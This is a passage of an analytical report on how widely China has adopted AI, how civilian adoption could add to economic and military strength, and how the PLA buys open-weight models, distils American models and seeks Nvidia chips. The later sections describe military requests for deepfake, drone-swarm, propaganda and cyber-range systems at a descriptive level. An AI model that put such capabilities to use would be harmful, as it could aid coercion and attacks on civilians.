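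Yang's claim that China has overtaken the United States rests mostly on data from OpenRouter, an American marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In the week to 5 April 2026, its users ran 13 trillion tokens on Chinese models and 3 trillion on American ones. These figures are good evidence that Chinese models are popular and cheap, but poor evidence about deployment in China, because many of the users are outside the country. OpenRouter's own chief operating officer attributes much of the demand to agents that American companies run, which counts as American deployment even though the models are Chinese.

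American developers are far ahead in revenue, however. 虎嗅网 puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at over $100 billion, and ByteDance's from AI at about $4 billion. Even with the Chinese developers Zhipu ($1 billion) and MiniMax ($0.8 billion) included, the gap is about seventeen to one. Prices explain much of this gap but not all of it, since CAICT found that typical foreign models cost nearly nine times as much as Chinese ones. These companies have customers all over the world, so revenue is no better than tokens as a measure of national deployment, but it does suggest that American developers sell more work that customers value highly.

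### Data centres and factories

At the end of June 2026, China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity, 177% more than a year earlier, according to industry ministry figures reported in Xinhua's *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026). An exaflop is a billion billion operations a second. An H100 chip performs about a thousandth of that, so the national total equals roughly 2.2 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of 1.7 million six months earlier. The comparison is rough, because the Chinese total adds up rated speeds and ignores memory.

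The ministry put the utilisation of the country's computing facilities at 71.4%. It is unclear whether this means chips were busy 71.4% of the time or customers had rented 71.4% of them. A rented chip can sit idle, so the second would be a much weaker result.

Over 30% of Chinese manufacturers with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) use AI. This is probably the most useful official figure on adoption, because it covers a clearly defined group of firms and excludes consumers. It does not measure how much each firm uses AI, so a plant with one camera that checks for scratches counts the same as a plant that runs its whole production schedule with AI. A comparison with the United States would need a survey with the same size threshold and definition of use. Surveys that include very small businesses, or count only recent use in production, are likely to produce lower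 figures even if adoption is identical.

The ministry's grading of smart factories gives some idea of how deeply factories have adopted AI. By mid-2026 China had built more than 56,000 factories at the basic grade, 9,000 at the advanced grade and 500 at the "excellent" grade, and it was developing 15 at the leading grade. About six in seven are therefore at the lowest level. This could reflect a campaign that produces certificates or the early years of a real transition, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

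### The sceptics and what has happened since

Singer and Sheehan both wrote within weeks of the plan's release, and their doubts were more about money and engineering than statistics. Singer noted that venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half year on year in early 2025, to $4.7 billion in the second quarter, the lowest in a decade. The internet boom of the 2010s had spread quickly because mobile payments and delivery apps already worked and companies needed only cash to expand. AI has to be adapted to each place that uses it. In a hospital, for example, fitting it to medical routines, regulations and existing computer systems takes months or years. Singer expected most projects to run out of funding before that work was finished.

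Sheehan also cited strained local budgets as an obstacle. Government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, and many local governments were struggling to pay staff and contractors, let alone subsidise AI projects. Private investors also remembered the government's crackdown on technology companies. As a counterargument, Sheehan said that the richest cities, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, still had money, and that successful projects there could show firms elsewhere that adoption pays.

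A year later, the funding argument looks weaker. Computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, so funding was available, and clearly not only from venture capital. Customers are paying too, and MiniMax's annualized revenue rose from about $150 million in February 2026 to over $800 million in August. By June, more than 200 companies, twice as many as at the end of 2025, were each using over a trillion tokens a year through ByteDance's cloud, according to *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026), a report on the company's developer conference by the financial newspaper 证券时报. These companies work in manufacturing, finance and cars as well as the internet business.

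The later evidence does much less to answer the engineering argument. Money for data centres does not pay for rebuilding a hospital's records system, and two hundred heavy users is a small number for an economy of China's size. The ministry reports successes such as visual inspection that is more than six times as efficient as human inspectors and a 40% cut in preclinical research time for some drug candidates. These results come from the best adopters and don't show how much a typical adopter has gained.

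Data is another weak point, and officials again respond with a count. China had built over 126,000 "high-quality datasets" by August 2026, according to *“词元”何以成数博会热词* (向 and 高, 2026), a Xinhua report from a big-data trade fair. The count does not measure whether a mid-sized factory's maintenance records are good enough for an AI system to use. At the same fair, a vice-president of Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and other speakers warned that token volume does not equal business value and that errors by AI models could leave companies in breach of their contracts.

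Overbuilding of data centres by local governments was probably not the main problem in 2026. CAICT found that the average price of Chinese model services had nearly doubled since the second half of 2025 while use kept rising. Newer and better models may explain some of the increase, but a general glut of computing would have pushed prices down. In July the developer of Kimi K3 stopped taking new consumer subscriptions days after the model's release because demand had overwhelmed its capacity, according to a headline in TechNode's *China's daily AI token calls reach 140 trillion* (2026). A shortage in some places can still coexist with wasteful building in others. In November 2026 Liu was still promising to "resolutely avoid" low-quality duplicate construction and to set standards for measuring tokens, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景 健全词元计量计费、质量测评等标准规范* (2026).

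Officials may still meet their targets only on paper. The incentives Sheehan describes reward visible activity, and it is easy to use tokens without doing anything useful. Yang mentions bargaining bots on shopping sites that negotiate with each other and use large numbers of tokens for no commercial purpose. If provinces start to compete on token volume, it will become a less informative measure of adoption each year. The safest judgement for late 2026 is that adoption in China is wide, growing quickly and mostly shallow, though a minority of firms have gone much further.

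### Which uses matter to a rival

A foreign government should care more about what China uses AI for than about the total number of tokens it uses. No public source breaks that total down into chat, coding, factories and government, but there is some evidence on each.

Consumer chat and entertainment reach the most people. More than 200 million people use the Doubao app every day, yet it earned less than a million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). This use adds little to national strength in the short run, but it teaches people to work with AI and pays for, or at least justifies, data centres that could serve other purposes in a crisis.

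Coding agents matter more per user. Programming rose from 11% of OpenRouter's traffic to over 50% in about two years. Those figures are worldwide, and the Chinese share could differ, but ByteDance, Zhipu and their rivals all now compete on coding. Writing software faster helps every industry. Skill at coding also helps find flaws in other people's software, so coding agents are the civilian use closest to a cyber capability.

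Factory AI systems contribute to national power through the economy, but they barely show up in token counts. An inspection camera, for example, may run a small image model on a chip beside the production line and never send a token to the cloud. Services that use language models can also use few tokens. A hotel that uses an AI agent for pricing and routine online work uses several hundred thousand tokens a day, and a single AI-generated video may use as many as the hotel does in a month or more. If the political scientist Jeffrey Ding is right that national power follows from the broad spread of a general-purpose technology, these uses deserve more attention than total token counts.

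Government use is the hardest to see. State-owned enterprises and local governments rushed to install DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but Sheehan cites an assessment from a few months later that described the results as "shallow, narrow, and slow". By the 2026 trade fair, several cities had digital assistants that recognised dialects and handled applications in several languages. Ministries, insurers and manufacturers often run open-weight models on their own machines, and Yang points out that public rankings of token use omit this private deployment.

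## How civilian adoption adds to economic and military strength

Civilian use of AI can strengthen a country's military gradually, through the economy. If enough firms use AI well, for example in factory inspection cameras, each worker produces more, the government collects more tax from a larger economy, and the country has more industrial capacity that it could turn to weapons. The size of this effect depends mostly on how much growth AI adds, and economists disagree enormously about that.

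### From extra growth to defence budgets

A hypothetical economy produces $20 trillion a year, would grow by 2% a year without AI and always spends 2% of its output on defence. The table shows its position after ten years if AI adds zero, one or three percentage points to annual growth.

| Growth added by AI | Output in year ten | Defence budget in year ten | Extra defence spending over the ten years |
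|---|---|---|---|
| None | $24.4 trillion | $488 billion | None |
| 1 point a year | $26.9 trillion | $538 billion | $256 billion |
| 3 points a year | $32.6 trillion | $652 billion | $815 billion |

Because defence takes a constant share of output, the defence budget grows by the same percentage as output. One extra percentage point of growth a year makes both about 10% larger after ten years, and three extra points make them about 34% larger. One extra point adds only $4 billion to the defence budget in the first year, compared with $50 billion in the tenth.

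If AI adds one percentage point to a country's annual growth, a rival of the same initial size with no such boost could match its defence budget in year ten by raising defence spending from 2% to 2.2% of output, which is an ordinary budget decision. If AI adds three points, the rival would need to spend about 2.7%, a much heavier burden if sustained. A one-point advantage over a decade therefore probably matters less than how much each government chooses to spend on defence. If AI adds the same amount to growth in both countries, neither gains on the other.

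Small differences in growth rates lead to large differences in output over time. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, compares an American economy growing at 3.5% a year with one growing at 2.5%. By 2050, the faster-growing economy produces $54.7 trillion a year, 25% more than the slower one's $43.7 trillion. If each spent 3% of output on defence, the faster-growing economy would spend $330 billion more that year.

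A productive economy may also help an army use its money well. The political scientist Michael Beckley studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies tended to fight more effectively (cited in Ding and Dafoe, *Engines of Power*, 2021). But productive countries also tend to have better schools and administrations, which may explain the correlation, so AI might raise output without bringing the same military benefit.

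### How much growth AI might add

Published forecasts of AI's contribution to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Most economists' estimates are near the bottom of that range. SUERF's policy brief *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* cites estimates of 0.1 percentage points a year from Daron Acemoglu and about one point from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. The OECD paper that the brief summarises, which has the same title, estimates 0.4–1.3 points for the G7 economies most exposed to AI.

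Acemoglu and the Aghion-Bunel team used the same formula, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* points out, and reached very different results because they put different numbers into it. In its simplest form, the formula is:

**Productivity gain = share of output that AI affects × average cost saving on that output**

Acemoglu estimates that AI will affect about 5% of output and raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, which implies an average cost saving of about 14% on the affected output. If AI instead affected half of all output and cut its cost by 20%, the gain would be 10% over the decade, or about one percentage point a year. Neither scenario requires exotic technology, so which is more realistic depends on how many kinds of work AI can do.

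AI Frontiers attributes the spread in forecasts to disagreements over tasks, institutions and research. Acemoglu divides work into easy tasks, which have a clear measure of success, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, where AI can only imitate average human performance. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia whose scenarios reach growth of 18% a year, sees difficulty as a continuous scale and expects AI to keep mastering harder tasks. The article describes the gap between the two forecasts as 25-fold, but it compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate, and the gap is more than 200-fold when both are annual.

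Even a capable system may spread slowly if hospitals, insurers and regulators have to approve each use. OECD economists give these delays a lot of weight. Goldman Sachs, by contrast, expects investors to pay for whatever earns a return, and forecasts that AI will raise annual labor productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points.

The very high growth forecasts depend on AI doing research as well. Earlier inventions such as electricity made countries richer, but growth then settled back towards its old rate because the number of human researchers still limited the supply of new ideas. If AI systems can do the research, the supply of ideas grows with the number of chips, and economic growth could keep accelerating.

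Much of the disagreement about AI's effect on growth is about what an economy would do with very capable AI, not just how capable AI will become. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists to imagine that by 2030 AI performs at the level of highly competent chief executives and robots can run autonomous factories. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average and expected growth of 3.5% a year if it happened. Growth in Korinek's highest scenario is about five times that.

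American data from 2026 show small effects so far. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI had contributed little to productivity growth and that the recent pickup probably had older causes. The economist Jason Furman sees the beginnings of a debatable gain. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (2026), he estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%, because the country imports most of the equipment. Adding the associated rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%.

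Furman's figures measure extra demand, which is spending on buildings, machines and consumer goods. They leave out productivity, which is what links adoption to military strength. A country that builds data centres but gets little useful work out of them has a few years of extra construction and no lasting increase in what it can produce.

### From factories to weapons

A government can also draw on industrial capacity directly. This matters most in a long war, when supplies are limited by what factories can make, however much money the government has. Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began, and four years later its factories were producing 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap and plentiful electricity with much of the increase. Electric motors made mass production practical, and their share of installed horsepower in American manufacturing rose from under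 5% in 1899 to 55% in 1919. In the Second World War, American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

Electricity's contribution is hard to isolate because wartime governments also poured money and labour into aircraft factories. Ding and Dafoe acknowledge a study of five industrial countries that questions whether electrification raised manufacturing productivity, but they cite later work that found a general gain.

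*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives the most developed account of the industrial link for AI in China. It describes two processes that reinforce each other. In the digital one, Chinese developers publish open models, others adapt them, and the improvements feed into the next models. In the physical one, factories use the models and produce data that can't be collected from the internet.

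In Luong's physical loop, a manufacturer first fine-tunes a small version of an open model on images from its own production line. The model runs on a modest chip in the factory, and daily use produces more images, including examples of faults it missed. Engineers use these to improve the model, and the factory can then give it harder work. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the routine steps in agent systems at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost of frontier models. If so, a shortage of the best chips would do little to slow this loop.

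The evidence for the physical loop is much thinner than for the digital one. In the digital loop, developers have published over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. For the physical loop, Luong's main example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved about $140,000 a year. If every one of the roughly 65,000 smart factories that China's industry ministry had graded by mid-2026 saved as much, the total would be about $9 billion, or less than 0.1% of the country's output. Luong expects the gains to compound, so the savings from one early project may be a poor guide to later ones, but one factory is not enough evidence that the gains do compound.

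The loop also depends on factories sharing their data. If each plant keeps its images to itself, it improves only its own model, and the national advantage is little more than the sum of many small projects. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, is quoted by Luong as describing the country's high-quality data as "fragmented and scattered". Beijing has responded with data-sharing platforms and accounting rules that let companies list data as an asset.

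Luong does not trace the loop as far as weapons production. The connection is plausible, because a model that finds cracks in car parts can probably learn to find them in missile casings, and civilian drone makers use many of the same motors and batteries as military ones. Still, better inspection of car parts wouldn't fix a shortage of explosives or guidance components. AI-assisted manufacturing seems most likely to help with cheap weapons that armies use in large numbers, since their production most resembles civilian work.

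### Ding's theory of diffusion

Jeffrey Ding has made the fullest argument that spreading a technology matters more to national power than inventing it. His argument concerns general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. These keep improving, have uses in almost every industry, and need other inventions and new ways of working before they produce large gains. A factory that simply replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, and they did not appear across American manufacturing until the 1920s, about half a century after the first industrial dynamos.

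Ding's 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, applies this to the rise and decline of countries. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, recounts the book's main cases. Germany had the most celebrated chemists of the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through ordinary industry. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread more widely through the American economy, and Japan's challenge faded. Ding attributes the difference mainly to education that produces large numbers of competent engineers rather than a few brilliant ones.

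The evidence that civilian adoption adds to military strength comes from the history of electricity. Before the First World War, the Russian army sponsored electrical research, trained specialists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country. Its electric mines were good, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and few skilled workers. It imported transformers and measuring instruments, which it could not replace when the war cut off supplies. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans intercepted detailed Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners. Britain had a strong electrical industry to draw on and became very good at intercepting enemy signals.

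Russia was also poorer than Britain, so Ding and Dafoe tested whether poverty could explain the gap by comparing the two countries' submarines, which needed a narrower set of skills. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes equalled foreign ones. General poverty or a backward officer corps should have held back submarines as well, so the electrical industry probably had a separate effect. The evidence covers one technology and one pair of countries, and Ding and Dafoe say they cannot generalise far from it.

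Ding and Dafoe argue that acquiring a technology is not enough for an army to benefit from it, since a dynamo alone does not electrify an army. They are responding to scholars who expect civilian technologies to narrow military gaps because a weaker country can buy or copy them. Open-weight models seem to support those scholars' view because anyone can download one, but a ministry that does so still needs chips to run the model, staff who understand it and procedures that use its answers.

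Ding (2024), in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, argues that assessments of China put too much weight on its ability to produce new inventions and too little on its ability to spread them. A country has a diffusion deficit when it is much worse at spreading inventions than at producing them. Ding gives cloud computing as an example in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (ChinAI newsletter, 2026). China has giant cloud companies, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use the cloud.

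Cloud use is a reasonable guide to how readily firms change their computer systems, but it could understate AI use because Chinese firms and ministries often run open models on their own machines. Microsoft's estimates of AI use, which Luong cites, also show China behind, as Ding's figure does. In the second half of 2025, 28.3% of people in the United States used AI, compared with 16.3% in China, though Microsoft had weaker data for China. China probably still trailed in adoption at the end of 2025. Rapid growth in its AI use since then may have narrowed the gap, but wide and mostly shallow adoption is roughly what Ding's theory would predict for a country that is better at building a technology than at absorbing it.

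Daniel Drezner, one of the reviewers, says Ding's theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can tell in advance which inventions will turn out to be general-purpose. That is less of a problem for AI in 2026, since Carollo and colleagues think it already has all the usual characteristics of a general-purpose technology. Another reviewer, David Kang, argues that size matters more than Ding allows. China has four times the American population, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to match the American economy. Ding replies that power depends on efficiency as well as size, and that China's total output is still only about 65% of America's.

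Kang has the better argument about paying for weapons, because a defence budget comes out of total output. But closing the gap would take a long time at modest growth rates. If the United States grew by 2% a year and AI helped China to grow by 3%, China would need about 44 years to catch up from 65% of US output. If China grew by 5%, it would need about 15 years.

### Weeks or decades

Anthropic and Ding agree that adoption matters but disagree about how quickly it changes the balance of power. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper with two scenarios for American and Chinese AI, treats domestic adoption as one of four fronts in the competition. It warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. It also claims that when a model gains an ability such as autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls the model can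 field that ability "in weeks, not years".

Ding called this an article of faith. Ding's book found that more than ten general-purpose technologies spread slowly, and armies took decades to electrify. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but needed about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw orders from shore as a threat to their authority at sea. Most of the military value of electricity came from communications, lighting and the control of guns, rather than the electric death rays that writers around 1900 expected. Ding also points out that Anthropic's source for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where units already had drones and were under extreme pressure to modify them.

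However, the history of earlier technologies does not give a firm date for AI's widespread adoption. Ding and Dafoe count from the deep-learning advances of the early 2010s and add about forty years, the time electricity took, which gives the 2050s. AI Frontiers estimates that computers took twenty years to spread, which would give the early 2030s from the same starting point.

In 2025 and 2026, people adopted AI quickly wherever they could use it through software they already had. By late 2025, programming made up over half of the traffic on the OpenRouter marketplace. A Fortune headline displayed beside Messer's *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* (2026) reported in October 2026 that more than 10 million people had used Meta's Muse agent. The best support for Anthropic's claim is its own example of Firefox, whose developers gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in the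 spring of 2026 and fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

Those developers already had a code base, tests and a process for releasing fixes, so they could use a better model in their existing work. Most organisations are not in that position. In an analysis largely finished in June 2026, Carollo and colleagues found that American firms were adopting AI quickly but most used it lightly or not at all. Messer criticises companies for using AI to cut costs when they could use it to build new things.

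Even the organisations best prepared for AI have to rearrange their work. Ding describes an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing the agents' working environment. Ding sees this as a sign that the same change would take a long time across an economy or an army. The experiment can also support the view that adoption will be quick, since a small team found a way to work like this, and others can copy the method or use agents to help them adopt it. Ding accepts that AI could break the historical pattern if it speeds up its own development and spread.

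Both sides are partly right, because they describe different kinds of change. An organisation that already runs AI agents can switch to a better model in weeks, and that may be enough for finding software flaws. Coordinating swarms also requires drones, radios, testing and trained crews, so a new model alone would rarely be enough. Rebuilding factories, hospitals and army staffs around AI will take years at least, and the productivity data are consistent with that work having barely begun. But forty years now seems too long an estimate for the first large economic effects. A government should probably plan for them to arrive in five to fifteen years, and expect cyber capabilities much sooner.

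### How adoption could weaken a state

The adoption that raises output can also cost people their jobs. In the rapid-progress scenario, economists expected the share of American adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of the fall, or around ten million jobs, to AI. A loss of that size might be manageable over a quarter of a century, but within five years it could bring down governments. Anthropic's paper lists the ability to stay politically stable through the transition as a separate front in the competition with China, but does not develop the point.

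Job losses could also make tax revenue grow more slowly than the economy, because many governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a state takes 30% of wages and 15% of profits, and wages make up 60% of income. If AI makes the economy 10% larger but reduces the wage share to 50%, revenue rises by only 3%. Unemployed workers would also need support from that revenue. The state could change its taxes, but the owners of the most profitable companies would resist. China starts from a weak fiscal position, since its government revenue was already shrinking as a share of GDP.

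The United States is more exposed to a financial shock. In Furman's simulation, rising share prices account for about half of AI's boost to GDP. If investors lost confidence, most of the boost could disappear, and the economy would shrink by roughly as much as it had gained, but faster. A 0.6% fall in GDP would be painful but would not by itself change the balance of power. The shock could do more lasting damage by stopping construction of the data centres that companies and agencies had come to rely on.

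Data centres could become targets. In the Second World War, Allied planners made electricity a high-priority bombing target because so much of German industry depended on it. They later moved on to other targets, and an American survey after the war concluded that systematic attacks on the power system would have crippled German war production. A country that runs its logistics, payments and factory schedules through a few dozen large data centres has a similar weakness that an enemy might exploit with a cyberattack or by cutting the power. Small models running inside factories are much harder to disable at once, so the kind of adoption Luong describes in Chinese manufacturing may hold up better in a war than services that depend on the largest models.

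## How the Chinese military and its hackers draw on civilian AI

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) can benefit from civilian AI even before AI enlarges China's economy. It can buy products from civilian firms, download open-weight models for free, rent time on commercial chips and recruit people who learned their skills in civilian jobs. Researchers have documented the purchases and downloads fairly well, mostly from notices the PLA publishes, but they know much less about the chip rentals and recruitment.

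### Private firms as military suppliers

Chinese leaders have tried to connect civilian and military industry since the 1970s. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods, hoping it would help the economy and make them more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a central part of defence policy. Xi wants the armed forces to draw on the technology of the whole economy, and civilian firms to compete with the state conglomerates that have long dominated military supply.

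The best evidence on whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA) draws on civilian AI comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 PLA award notices for AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024 and examined the 338 organisations that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of these organisations were companies that reported no state ownership. Two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010, and as a group they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned enterprises or research institutions.

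The three-quarters figure relies on what companies disclosed about themselves, and McFaul and colleagues think many of these firms almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state. Counting firms also overstates the newcomers' importance, because 11 of the 15 most frequent winners were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties, and 25 organisations won 23% of all the contracts.

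The sums are small too. The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, over two years in which China spent several hundred billion dollars a year on its military. But the PLA published about 20% more of these notices between May and December 2024 (1,249) than in the same months of 2023 (1,039). So many young private companies now sell AI to the PLA. It is harder to tell whether they supply anything the PLA would depend on in a war, because the most sensitive contracts are presumably secret.

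### What the PLA has asked for

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) gathered more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick the requests out of a larger collection. The model also translated them, and the researchers read a large subset by hand, checking the Chinese text. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including drones, data collection and hardware that might run AI, so not every request was for an AI system.

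The PLA wanted AI for nearly every task that involves information. One unit asked for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to recognise submarines from sonar data, work out the orbits of satellites, or forecast unrest abroad from news and social media. Another wanted a deepfake system that could draw on material in at least ten languages. Probasco and colleagues noticed that the requests were concentrated in areas where the United States has an advantage, especially under the sea and in space. They also found many requests for tools that help commanders make decisions, which the PLA sees partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps.

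Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave the supplier only three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues infer that the PLA is trying out many cheap ideas and does not expect most of them to succeed. The deadlines also suggest that the PLA expects suppliers to adapt something they already have, since few firms could build a new system from scratch in three months.

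That collection predates DeepSeek's rise in early 2025. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, describes some later requests. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system that would translate, extract key information, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Other requests were for DeepSeek models to use in commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and in propaganda and "psychological attack". A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a closed network for practising attack and defence) that could work with DeepSeek and other large models.

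Other researchers have found the same pattern. In October 2025, the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from the previous six months, and private companies had won most of the contracts. The Taipei Times (2025) reports that Reuters found a dozen tenders from that year naming DeepSeek and only one naming Alibaba's Qwen. Dozens in half a year is very few compared with the roughly 25,000 notices that the PLA's procurement platform posts every day.

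The PLA has since named more models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises a November 2026 report by two committees of the US House of Representatives, which reviewed the PLA's purchasing records. In a May notice, the PLA asked for four model families, DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax, to run on an internal military network with no internet connection, where staff would use them to write software and build agents. Much of what an army does is ordinary office and hospital work, and in a July notice the PLA sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records and support clinical decisions.

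### How far the notices can be trusted

These notices show what someone in the PLA wanted, but not whether a supplier delivered it, whether it worked, or whether soldiers now use it. Both CSET teams say they cannot measure adoption. Outsiders also cannot check the wish-list study against its sources, because the notices are no longer online and CSET withheld the references as too sensitive.

The notices omit secret purchases, so they understate what the PLA buys. But they could also overstate what it needs, because an officer who wants to look modern has a reason to write "DeepSeek" into a request whether or not the unit needs it, much as local officials did after the national AI plans. McFaul and Bresnick announced a fuller study of the PLA's purchases of language models. It was not among the newest reports CSET listed in early October 2026, and it would need evidence of delivery and use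 to settle the question of scale.

A few accounts describe actual use. The Jamestown Foundation reported that in May 2025 a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said the institute's team was using DeepSeek in its research. The institute belongs to a state aircraft maker, so this is evidence of use in the arms industry, not by soldiers in the field.

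### Open models on closed networks

Open-weight models appeal to militaries mainly because they can run them in secret. Staff download the parameters, move them to an isolated network and run the model on their own machines, without sending queries to the developer or needing a contract with it. A developer that objects to military use can do little to prevent it after publishing the model.

Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models through distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that the technique was common among researchers linked to the PLA, based on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, over 60 of which a Jamestown fellow had analysed. Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and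 cyber warfare, judged outside models unsuitable for classified information. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks.

Distillation also makes models small enough for weapons. A 2024 paper from the PLA's National University of Defence Technology described shrinking an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and keep navigating after it lost communications. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a small target-recognition model on field hardware in a simulated naval operation. These were experiments, but they suggest that a military can get a lot of use from models that need very little computing power.

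PLA experts disagree about how useful DeepSeek's models are. One paper cited by the Jamestown Foundation describes DeepSeek as small enough for drones, at about an eighth the size of OpenAI's GPT-4. This can only be true of cut-down versions. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air-defence academy accept that the full R1 is too large for small vehicles. They also warn that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gives unstable advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes found in evaluations that response times varied and that results were hard to reproduce on a disrupted network. An air-defence unit can't tolerate such faults, though a ministry using the models to draft letters could.

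### Does the PLA want American chips?

McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests the PLA made between 2023 and 2026 for American-designed AI hardware, and they describe three in detail. But Jensen Huang, as Nvidia's CEO, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk, and that China does not need them to build its military.

| Date | What the PLA unit asked for | Stated purpose |
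|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips | Not described |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100s | Modelling electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with DeepSeek and Qwen models |
| July 2025 | A server with Nvidia H20s | Simulation for a "demonstration and verification system" |

These requests show that some in the PLA want Nvidia's chips, but they are weaker evidence that China's military needs them. Sixteen H100s fill two standard machines, while China's total AI computing capacity in mid-2026 was equal to roughly 2.2 million H100s. The two requests with a stated purpose were for research and simulation, so Huang could still be right that the PLA avoids American chips in equipment it would use in war. Many other notices require Chinese technology, and 100 Trust, one of the PLA's larger private suppliers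 of AI hardware, builds its machines mainly with Huawei processors.

The requests also don't show how many chips arrived. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, sees no sign that American companies sell chips to the PLA and thinks third-party distributors probably do. Bresnick also reports that the Trump administration's nominee to lead the National Security Agency told Congress that the PLA was "aggressively" seeking American chips. The nominee may have relied on non-public intelligence, so the statement deserves some weight, but it doesn't include a quantity either.

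American chips can also help the PLA indirectly. DeepSeek trained its best-known models on Nvidia hardware, and the PLA can run those models on Huawei hardware. This route is probably more important than obtaining American chips directly, because every unit can copy the finished model. Bresnick adds that some military uses, particularly recognising objects in images, do not necessarily need advanced chips, so a chip shortage might not affect them.

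The July 2024 request is the clearest published example of the PLA seeking shared commercial capacity. Ten million core-hours is equivalent to about 1,140 processor cores running for a year. A unit that rents this much for one project avoids buying a machine that would later stand idle, and it can use chips it might not be able to import. But it has to trust the supplier with its data, which rules out much military work.

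### What AI adds to state hacking

Chinese state hackers were effective before they had good language models. In the campaigns that American officials call Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon, they broke into American telecommunications networks and critical infrastructure. Such hackers highly value software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, because no fix exists. Until recently, finding such a flaw could take a skilled person months or years.

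Very few people were good at finding software flaws. Risky Business' *How China's Cyber Ecosystem Feeds Off Its Superstar Hackers* describes a research team at Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, that reported many flaws in Google's Android system. Between 2017 and 2020, Mingjian Zhou submitted over 60% of them, alone or with a few colleagues. A state that depends on so few experts can lose much of its capability when two or three of them retire or refuse to help. China had been trying for years to reduce this dependence. *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021) describes government-backed competitions to automate the discovery, exploitation and repair of software flaws.

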